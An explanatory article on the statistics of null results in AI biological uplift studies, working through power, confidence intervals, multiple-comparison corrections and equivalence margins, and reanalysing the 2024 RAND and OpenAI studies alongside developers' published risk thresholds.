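# Interpreting null results in AI biological uplift studies with Bayes factors and equivalence bounds

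## What a finding of no significant uplift says and leaves open

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, compared with using the internet alone. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with a language model and the internet and the other with only the internet, and everyone attempts the same task. Graders then score the results, preferably without knowing which group each came from. Researchers estimate uplift, the improvement caused by access to the model, as the difference between the two groups' average scores or success rates.

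In biology, the tasks stand in for parts of making a biological weapon: writing a plan, finding information, or carrying out a harmless laboratory procedure that calls for similar skills. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies in biology and other fields, and notes that the results of such studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI models. Because a great deal of biological information is already online, the internet-only group is needed to measure what the model adds. Volunteers also differ in knowledge, patience and skill, so they are assigned to groups at random. Only chance can then put more of the able people in one group, and statistical methods can estimate how large a gap chance alone is likely to produce.

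Several biological uplift studies have found no statistically significant difference between the groups, which is called a null result. RAND, a US research organization, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each published one in January 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two further studies by the AI company Anthropic, a trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift and a laboratory test with 8 people that found no evidence of any. It also lists studies with large effects, including one in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI models.

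A null result can occur because the model helped little or not at all, or because it helped a good deal but the study was too small, or the scores too variable, for the effect to be detected. Distinguishing these cases requires a few standard quantities, which a hypothetical study can illustrate.

### The standard quantities, in one invented study

Suppose a study has 100 volunteers, 50 in each group, and graders score their work from 0 to 100. The AI group averages 46 points and the internet-only group 42, so the observed uplift is 4 points. Within each group the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so roughly two thirds of people score within 20 points of their group's average.

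With scores that variable, repeating the study with new volunteers would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary across repeats. For two groups of n people each and a standard deviation of s, it is s × √(2/n), which here is 20 × √(2/50) = 4 points.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the model made no difference. The observed gap of 4 points is one standard error, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large about 32 percent of the time, so p = 0.32. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which in this study requires a gap of almost 8 points (1.96 standard errors). Because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the uplift is zero, 0.32 is not the probability that the uplift is zero.

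A 95 percent confidence interval is the observed gap plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 4 ± 8, or from about −4 to 12 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true uplift. It is more useful here to read the interval as the set of values for the true uplift that the data do not reject at the 5 percent level. These include zero, an uplift of 11 points, and a 3-point drop in scores caused by the model.

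A false negative is a null result from a study of something that does have an effect. Power is the probability of avoiding one, and it rises with the size of the effect. If the true uplift were 8 points, the observed gap would reach the 8-point threshold for significance only about half the time, so power would be 52 percent and the risk of a false negative 48 percent. If the true uplift were 4 points, power would be 17 percent.

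The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find significant with a stated probability, usually 80 or 90 percent. For 80 percent, it is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so 80 percent of the time), or 11.2 points when the standard error is 4 points. For 90 percent, it is 13 points. Researchers can calculate it before they recruit anyone, provided they can guess the standard deviation. Lenth (2001), in *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, bases that guess on past experience with similar experiments and subjects.

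The minimum detectable effect also depends on the significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, to keep false positives out of a young field. That threshold would raise the invented study's minimum detectable effect from 11.2 to 14.6 points. A stricter threshold makes a study more likely to miss a real effect unless the researchers also recruit more people.

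### The same p-value from a small study and a large one

Two more invented studies use the same task and have the same standard deviation of 20 points, but one has 16 participants and the other has 1,600. Both sizes are plausible, since the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

| | 16 participants | 1,600 participants |
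|---|---|---|
| People per group | 8 | 800 |
| Observed uplift | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard error | 10 points | 1 point |
| p-value | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −16 to 26 points | −1.5 to 2.5 points |
| Minimum detectable effect (80 percent power) | about 30 points | 2.8 points |

(With eight people per group the multiplier is 2.14 and not 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate in so small a sample.)

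Both teams could accurately report "no significant uplift, p = 0.6", but the larger study is much more informative. With 1,600 participants, its data would be surprising if the true uplift were about 2.5 points or more on a 100-point scale. The study with 16 participants provides almost no information, since its data are consistent with a model that is useless, one that hinders people, and one that raises scores by 25 points.

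Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought nobody should treat the RAND and OpenAI results as conclusive. He pointed out that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. In the invented case, if the gap were still 5 points with 800 people per group, it would be five standard errors wide and have a p-value below one in a million. But a larger study might just as well have found a gap of half a point.

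A very small sample can settle little about uplift, as a 2025 pilot study shows. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT and the internet finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Those counts give a p-value of 0.52 (Fisher's exact test) and a 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates of about −16 to +73 percentage points (Newcombe's method). After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet-only group had finished. The team says the pilot lacked the power to yield significant results and describes its data as consistent with uplift, but the data are also consistent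 with no uplift.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling non-significant trials "negative", because the word wrongly implies that they found no effect. One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. It enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation in its report had suggested 1,800, and had a 5 percent chance of reaching significance if the difference its investigators cared about was real. A test at the 5 percent level reaches significance that often when there is no difference, so the result gave almost no evidence about whether the treatments differed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

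A real effect can go unrecognized even after many studies with null results. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect. Pooling all 24 showed a clear 22 percent reduction in deaths, and the long run of non-significant results had delayed recognition of a treatment that worked. Counting null uplift studies without asking how large an effect each could have detected risks the same error.

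Researchers cannot always run larger studies. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) gathered the views of people who had run such tests. They reported that the experiments are long and that the cost often forces researchers to accept fewer participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* advises that reports make plain what a study does and does not have the power to show. Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people vary so much, and that researchers should aim for rich description of where participants succeed and fail. Such description can help explain how a model helps, but someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how large the help could be. An interval provides that information, even when it is as wide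 as −16 to +73 points.

### Why power calculated afterwards does not help

Observed power, calculated by plugging the observed effect into the power formula, is not a sound way to interpret a null result. Some researchers use it to check whether a study had enough power, reasoning that if observed power is high and the result is still not significant, the effect is probably absent. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that the calculation cannot support this inference. They also found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment.

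Observed power adds no information to the p-value, because both depend only on z, the observed gap divided by its standard error. Observed power is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 − z, plus a tiny contribution from the opposite direction. A result exactly at p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50 percent, and any less significant result has a lower one, so in an ordinary test of this kind a nonsignificant result never has high observed power. At p = 0.6, observed power is about 8 percent, whether the invented study has 16 participants or 1,600. Anyone who relied on observed power would dismiss both studies as too weak, even though the larger one estimates the uplift to within a few points.

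Hoenig and Heisey also reject treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper bound on the true effect, on the grounds that a larger effect would have been detected. They give an example with an observed mean of 2 and a standard error of 1.0255, which just misses significance. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data do not reject a true value of 4, even though the test would have had a 97 percent chance of reaching significance if the true value were 4. The argument from power goes wrong because it ignores how narrowly the result missed the threshold.

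Judging a null result only by its minimum detectable effect can also make a comparison look far weaker than it was. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a paper about how AI agents recover when their software tools fail, compares 114 matched pairs of runs and reports a difference of zero, with a minimum detectable effect of 17 percentage points and a 95 percent interval from −5.26 to 5.26. It warns that none of its null results can count as equivalence. That warning is sound as a default, but the interval here excludes differences much above 5 points. An interval that narrow implies a minimum detectable effect of about 7.5 points. The published 17 is close to what the formula gives if one ignores the matching of the runs.

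Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), a research methods blog post, accepts the criticism of post-hoc power for a single non-significant result but denies that it condemns every power calculation made after a study. In one example, the observed effect is 0.43 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.80, and the implied power ranges from 6 to 99 percent. A researcher who plans a new study around that estimate faces the same uncertainty, so the timing of the calculation cannot be the problem. This seems right. Power for an uplift chosen independently of the results, such as the smallest that would worry a regulator, fairly describes a study's design whenever it is calculated. To interpret the data, researchers can rely on the interval instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* accordingly suggests reporting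 the estimate, the interval and the minimum detectable effect together.

### The cost of false reassurance

Testing at the 0.05 level limits how often studies report effects that do not exist, which is usually the error most worth guarding against. In safety testing, missing a real effect can be worse. A study that wrongly suggests a model helps people toward biological weapons leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release. If the study instead misses real uplift, the developer may release the model to millions of people, and the release cannot be undone if anyone can download the model.

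OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports a null result, says that false negatives in evaluations of this kind are "potentially much more costly than false positives" because they make the test less reliable as a tripwire, an early signal that a model needs closer scrutiny. It also acknowledges that its sample of 100 people was large enough to detect only very large effects.

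Altman and Bland had raised the same worry about public health, with pesticide residues in drinking water among their examples, and asked whether a lack of clear evidence could justify doing nothing. Hoenig and Heisey propose changing the null hypothesis. The usual test assumes that there is no effect unless the data show otherwise, so a small, noisy study tends to end in a finding of "no effect". If researchers instead assume that the effect is large unless the data show that it is small, a small, noisy study proves nothing, and whoever claims safety must still provide the evidence.

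An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. Its null hypothesis is that the uplift is at least as large as a chosen margin, the largest uplift one is prepared to call negligible, so rejecting it supports the claim that the uplift is small. Bayesian estimation combines the data with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the uplift before seeing the data, to produce a posterior distribution. The posterior gives the probability that the uplift exceeds any given size. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under the hypothesis of no uplift than under a stated alternative.

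## What the RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 did and found

RAND and OpenAI released their null results within a week of each other. Both tested models from 2023, so the results are out of date as evidence of what AI can do. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, that more recent models do raise the risk. The two studies are still useful for learning to interpret a null result, because RAND published every team's score and critics challenged OpenAI's statistics publicly and in detail.

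### The RAND study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested whether people plan a biological attack better with a language model than with the internet alone. Each of 12 three-person teams played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model, called LLM A for one and LLM B for the other. The researchers withheld the models' real names, although *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes the study as a test of GPT-4.

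Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. The exercise involved no laboratory work.

Eight experts then scored every plan from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). Four scored biological feasibility, and the other four, who were security specialists, scored operational feasibility. They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days, explained their highest and lowest scores to each other, and submitted final scores. Mouton and colleagues calculated a plan's "viability" as the geometric mean of its two feasibility scores, which is the square root of their product. For example, the internet-only team in scenario 1 had 3.75 for biology and 2.75 for operations, so its viability was √(3.75 × 2.75) = 3.21. The geometric mean penalizes lopsided plans, since scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, compared with 3 for two scores of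 3.

These are the 12 viability scores:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

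Readers can reproduce the main p-value from the table with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. It gives a standard error of 0.46 points and a p-value of 0.64. The test does not account for some scenarios being harder than others, but comparing teams only with others in the same scenario gives a similar p-value of 0.59.

The small difference in the combined score (−0.22) comes from two larger differences in opposite directions. Teams with a model averaged 0.75 points lower than the internet-only teams on biological feasibility (p = 0.37) and 0.31 points higher on operational feasibility (p = 0.41). The largest gain was on operational feasibility for the LLM A teams, which scored 0.88 points higher (p = 0.14). None of these differences is statistically significant, and with so few teams, some differences of this size are expected by chance.

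### Why the sample is 12 teams

The study's sample size is 12, because the researchers assigned access to a model by team and each team produced one plan. Eight experts judged all 12 plans, which makes 96 ratings. Having eight ratings of a plan helps establish how good it was, but not how well another team would have done under the same conditions. Differences between teams could create or hide a gap between the groups with and without a model.

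If 800 experts had rated each plan, the researchers would have known the quality of all 12 plans almost exactly, but they would still have had only four internet-only teams, any of which might have been unusually good or bad. The experts' ratings were also not independent, since the experts discussed the plans before settling on their scores. No expert gave a viability score, because each judged only biology or only operations.

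If individual ratings varied about as much as the plans' scores did, mistakenly treating the 96 ratings as independent would divide the standard error by √8, reducing it from 0.46 points to 0.16. A gap of about a third of a point would then look significant. The three members of each team worked on the same plan, so the 36 people should not be counted as independent observations either.

With only four internet-only teams, one unusual score can strongly affect the group's average. The team in scenario 4 had the lowest internet-only score and was the only team in the study to spend the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. Mouton and colleagues suspect it underperformed. Without scenario 4, the gap between the groups would grow from −0.22 to −0.57 points.

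Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. But 1.0 point is the observed gap at which a result becomes statistically significant, and a true uplift of that size would produce a significant result only about half the time. The minimum detectable effect with 80 percent power, calculated from the 12 scores, is about 1.4 points, which would raise an average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.9. On RAND's scale, that is roughly the difference between a plan with significant flaws and one with several modest flaws. Detecting 0.22 points with 80 percent power would take about 400 teams, more than 30 times the study's sample.

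### Three extra teams

RAND also ran three teams outside the main comparison, all using a model in scenario 3. Two of them had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. One scored 2.12 with LLM A and the other scored 1.25 with LLM B, the third-lowest and lowest scores among all 15 teams. RAND added the third team after seeing that some teams were getting little help from the models. Its members had a lot of experience with language models but none in biology or operations. It used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest score in the study.

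None of these scores measures uplift, because no team of the same kind worked with the internet alone. Without a model, the two weak teams might have done just as badly or even worse. Mouton and colleagues examined the strong team's chat logs and concluded that its success came from diligent reading of the scientific literature and owed little to the model. The strong team's score is also somewhat inflated. Only four experts rated its plan, without the joint discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would leave this team at about 4.7, behind the best of the original 12.

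The extra teams are more useful as a measure of noise. Three teams worked on the same scenario with the same model, LLM B, and scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. Walsh concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a language model, and Mouton and colleagues say much the same. Twelve teams with such varied members were poorly suited to detecting the model's effect, so the effect is not necessarily small.

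### RAND's conclusion compared with its data

Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack lay "beyond the capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023, though they did not measure how far beyond. RAND's press release, which Walsh quotes, goes further and claims that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". But on the report's final page, Mouton and colleagues write that "our results do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

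The comparison between the groups supports only the last of these statements. A gap of −0.22 with a standard error of 0.46 is compatible with both a harmful effect of more than a point and an uplift of about 0.8. The idea of a frontier comes from research on management consultants that the report cites. Consultants with AI produced work of more than 40 percent higher quality on tasks within the models' abilities, but were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct answer on tasks outside them. Placing attack planning outside the frontier therefore means claiming that the models gave no useful help, which a p-value of 0.64 cannot establish.

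Mouton and colleagues also found that no plan scored as satisfactory, with or without a model, and that the best of the 12 scored 5.11. This supports the narrower claim that these participants could not produce a workable plan with these models in the time they had. But the internet-only teams also failed, so the low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task. The researchers acknowledge that their participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that the study design may have kept anyone from developing a realistic plan. They note that either problem could produce a null result whether or not the models were dangerous.

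Low scores can also hide a benefit from AI through a floor effect, in which every group scores so low that a real difference has little room to show. RAND's scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, so they were not all at the floor. But the geometric mean has a similar effect, because a serious flaw in one half of a plan lowers the score for the whole plan. In scenario 3, the team with LLM A beat the internet-only team by 1.5 points on operations, but it scored 1.25 on biology and received one of the lowest viability scores.

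The researchers also read the chat logs and found no answer that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet. This is probably their best evidence for a small effect, although it depends on their judgment of what counts as an advantage. One team said that LLM A "just saves time", which a score for plan quality would capture only if the team used the saved time well. The participants' impressions were not reliable. The team with LLM B in scenario 1 was generally pleased with its model but received the lowest score of the 12.

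The logs also show that LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. LLM B refused less often, but it was slow, and its users had to check its answers. The study therefore measured how much the models could help people with safeguards in place. It did not test how much they could have helped without safeguards, so it is misleading to say that the scores measure "capability".

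### The OpenAI study

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each of five stages in creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks around different agents and processes so that nobody would learn a complete method. OpenAI limited the study to 100 participants partly to expose as few people as possible to dangerous information.

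The study had five measures. Graders who did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4 scored accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10. The researchers also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. Among students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks seem easier, and scores for innovation were low in every group.

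OpenAI is cautious about the gains in completeness, which may partly reflect longer answers. A language model writes long answers, while a person using a search engine may find a detail and not bother to write it down.

The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, which makes their accuracy gains hard to compare. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, whereas the students had the standard version, and some of them spent a good deal of time dealing with its refusals. By one count, about 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1 percent of the experts'. The gap between the experts' accuracy gain of 0.88 and the students' 0.25 could come from expertise, from the refusals, or from chance.

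OpenAI's sessions lasted at most five hours, far less than the seven weeks RAND allowed, but few participants reached the limit. The median participant finished in about three hours, and only two of the 100 did not finish. A determined attacker would be unlikely to stop after three hours, and the study cannot show whether GPT-4 would have been more or less useful over several weeks. The participants' version of GPT-4 also could not browse the web or run data analysis, and some participants with access to GPT-4 chose not to use it.

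The grading may also have hidden some of the help. Someone who missed an early step received no credit for later steps in that part of the answer, on the reasoning that the procedure would already have failed. Walsh objected that a person who made one early error could score about as badly as someone who found nothing. If GPT-4 mainly helped people with the later steps, the accuracy scores might barely show it.

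### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences, but that result depends on a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests at once.

If a model makes no difference and researchers run ten independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. With 50 tests it is 92 percent. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive to 5 percent or less. The threshold becomes 0.005 for ten tests and 0.001 for 50.

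OpenAI compared the groups separately for each measure, task and cohort, using one-sided t-tests, which test only for an improvement. With five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, this made 50 comparisons, ten of them on accuracy. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at 0.05 has 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.71 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.005 (0.05 divided by 10), the effect has to be 1.0 standard deviation, and at 0.001 (0.05 divided by 50), almost 1.2. Correcting for multiple comparisons therefore made the study, which could already detect only large effects, much less sensitive.

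OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing tested. The footnote does not name a cohort, but it must refer mainly to the experts, because a gain of 0.25 points among 50 students could be significant only if the standard deviation of their average scores were no more than about half a point, which is implausibly small on a ten-point scale.

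Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, focused on this footnote in an essay published soon after the study. He argued that a Bonferroni correction is meant for fishing expeditions, in which researchers make many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one stands out. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and should have tested it once, on the combined accuracy scores. OpenAI itself acknowledged that this result would have been significant.

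Marcus is right on this point. A correction makes sense for finding out which of the five tasks GPT-4 helped with, because with enough tasks one of them will stand out by luck. Whether GPT-4 helped at all is a single question, or two if experts and students are considered separately. Combining the tasks also gives a better test, because averaging five scores per person cancels some of the luck in each. OpenAI considered false negatives the more serious error for a study like this, so it was odd to choose a correction that makes them more common.

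The uncorrected result is still fairly weak evidence. A one-sided p-value just below 0.05 corresponds to a two-sided one just below 0.10, and OpenAI published no plan that singled out total accuracy in advance. Correcting only for testing two cohorts would lower the threshold to 0.025, and the footnote does not give enough detail to tell whether the result would pass. The correction does not change the estimate that experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher.

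Marcus also makes several less convincing arguments. One is that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, the level that OpenAI had chosen as a cause for concern. Marcus compares this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance, and concludes that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

Unlike coin tosses, the results on the five tasks are not independent, because the same 50 experts did all five. If the more capable experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task, even if GPT-4 were useless. This matters more the more strongly a person's results on different tasks are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one particular group leads on all five is 1 in 6. With a perfect correlation, it is 1 in 2.

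OpenAI had run a test that avoids the problem. It counted how many of the five tasks each expert completed with a score of 8 or more and compared the counts in the two groups. Each expert contributes a single number, so the relation between tasks does not matter. The effect was moderately large but not significant. Marcus is right that such a cutoff throws away information, so this result does not negate the one for total accuracy.

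Marcus also points to one task on which 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and suggests that experts were "four times more likely" to succeed. If GPT-4 had made no difference, at least four of the five experts who succeeded would have been in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time (a one-sided Fisher's exact test on the published counts). The 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points. A correction for multiple comparisons is appropriate here because Marcus picked this task after seeing the results for all of them.

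He doubted that there would be "any question about significance at all" with a larger sample, but he was assuming the gap would stay the same size. A friend of his who knows statistics predicted that a more elaborate analysis would find a "massively significant" effect, since nine of the ten comparisons went the same way. Neither reports running that analysis, and counting the nine comparisons has the same flaw as counting the coins. He was also mistaken in complaining that OpenAI never named its statistical test, since the study's appendix describes the t-tests and a second method that gave the same results.

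### What OpenAI and others made of the results

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". "At most" implies an upper bound, but the 0.88 points reported for experts was a best estimate, and the true figure could as easily be higher as lower. If the standard error was 0.4 points, for example, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.7. In the same report, OpenAI also interprets its results to mean that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". That is a fairer summary, but the "at most" wording was what reached the public. Bloomberg, as Marcus quotes it, reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk.

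Walsh thought that both organizations had overstated their results, because RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested finding information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon. He also doubted that results from OpenAI's single threat scenario would generalize, although the five tasks covered five different agents and processes. He slightly overstated the effect of the correction when he wrote that OpenAI's results would have been significant without it, since OpenAI had conceded this only for total accuracy.

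The two studies' p-values are more alike than their estimates. RAND's teams did slightly worse with a model, while OpenAI's participants did better, especially the experts. OpenAI suggests that its research version of GPT-4, larger sample, different scoring and shorter tasks for individuals may explain the difference. But the difference may not need explaining, because RAND's estimate was so uncertain that its data are compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one.

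Later reviewers nevertheless cited the two results together as reassurance. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research on AI and biological weapons and concluded that access to information through current language models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack compared with the internet. It acknowledged the small samples and immature methods of the studies it relied on, but also said that the existing evidence "suggests there is not statistically significant uplift". This wording treats statistical significance as a property of the uplift, when it is a property of a study's result.

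Peppin and colleagues also noticed that the same company, Gryphon Scientific, took part in both studies. It supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight judges in RAND's study. For OpenAI, it wrote the tasks, designed the scoring rubrics and provided the expert who graded the answers. Nothing suggests that the company did this work badly, but if its specialists were wrong about what makes a plan or an answer good, both studies would share the error. The two null results are therefore weaker evidence than two from separate groups of experts would be.

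## Deciding how much uplift would matter

OpenAI called its experts' gain in accuracy at most mild but had not set a limit separating a mild average gain from a serious one. Whether an uplift is small can be tested only against a margin, the largest uplift one would call negligible. RAND's data, for example, are compatible with an uplift of up to about 0.8 points on its nine-point scale, which is enough to conclude that the uplift was small if the margin is 1 point, but not if it is half a point.

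Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, someone who knows that the interval ends at 0.8 can choose a reasonable-sounding margin of 1 point and guarantee that the model passes. That person may work for the company that wants to release the model. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers in advance how well a test task represents the real one, and registering beforehand what each possible result would imply. OpenAI's 2024 report asked how developers could set such limits ahead of time, and admitted that turning scores into a risk threshold is difficult.

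Along with a number, whoever sets the margin has to specify the task, the kind of people attempting it, what the comparison group may use, and whether to measure uplift as a difference or a ratio.

### Standardized effect sizes

The easiest margin to set is a standardized effect size, which is the uplift divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and many researchers use his labels. Applying them takes no knowledge of biology, and they allow comparisons between studies with different scoring scales. RAND's uplift of 0.8 points equals about 0.9 standard deviations of the plans' scores, so it would count as large by these labels, even though it falls within a margin of 1 point.

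The weakness of a margin set in standard deviations is that it depends on who takes part. Suppose a model raises everyone's score by 10 points. The uplift is 1 standard deviation among volunteers of similar ability, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but only half a standard deviation in a more mixed group, whose scores have a standard deviation of 20. A team could therefore bring the uplift below its margin by recruiting a more varied group, although the model would help each person just as much. Lenth criticized the use of standardized effect sizes in planning studies because they let researchers avoid asking what size of effect matters in practice. Standardized effect sizes are a reasonable stopgap for a new task, when nobody knows how much a point on the scale matters.

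### A score that marks a workable plan

Researchers can instead base the margin on what a score means. On OpenAI's accuracy scale, only a 10 meant that a person had completed the step, but OpenAI also considered scores close to 10 worrying and set its threshold for concern at 8. With this cutoff, a rise from 7 to 9 counts but a rise from 3 to 5 does not, which makes sense if an answer that scores 5 is useless in practice.

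A cutoff turns scores into success rates, but to set a margin, someone still has to decide how large a rise in the success rate is acceptable. On the task that Marcus singled out, the share of experts who reached 8 was 12 percentage points higher with GPT-4, and OpenAI had no stated limit against which to judge that difference. OpenAI also tried cutoffs of 7, 9 and 10, and found 9 and 10 uninformative because very few people scored that high on most tasks. The results at 7 and 8 were similar, so the choice of cutoff mattered little here, but in another study it could determine the conclusion.

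Cutoffs also discard a lot of information when few people succeed. If RAND's study had counted only satisfactory plans as successes, none of the eight teams with a model would have succeeded. That result is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to 31 percent.

### Developers' published thresholds

AI companies publish thresholds at which they promise to add safeguards. If researchers used one of these thresholds as the margin, their study would be tied to the decision it is meant to inform, and they could not adjust the margin to suit their results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes a threshold on which six member companies had largely converged. The table compares it with the corresponding thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling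 Policy* (2026).

| | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with | Number for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" threshold | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic weapons | Not specified | None |
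| Frontier Model Forum | People with limited scientific expertise | "Significantly enabling" them to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats | Other available resources | None |

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous and that developers have to use their own judgment about it. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's wording because it could refer to enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. A study could easily distinguish those two cases, but the threshold doesn't specify what share of novices would meet it.

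OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Neither document converts these figures into an amount of uplift. The wording of the thresholds may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

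The choice of comparison matters as much as the missing number. OpenAI's threshold uses a 2021 baseline, from before ChatGPT existed. A trial whose comparison group uses today's internet, including search engines that write AI answers, could therefore find less uplift than it would against that baseline. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fixing the year keeps the baseline from shifting. If the comparison group's tools improve along with the models, measured uplift can stay flat while people with AI become more capable. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time.

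Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives uplift thresholds and results for one trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a model. Anthropic's threat analysis implied that a fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, compared with 42 percent for the group with Sonnet 4 (an uplift of 1.70 times) and 63 percent for the group with Opus 4 (2.53 times).

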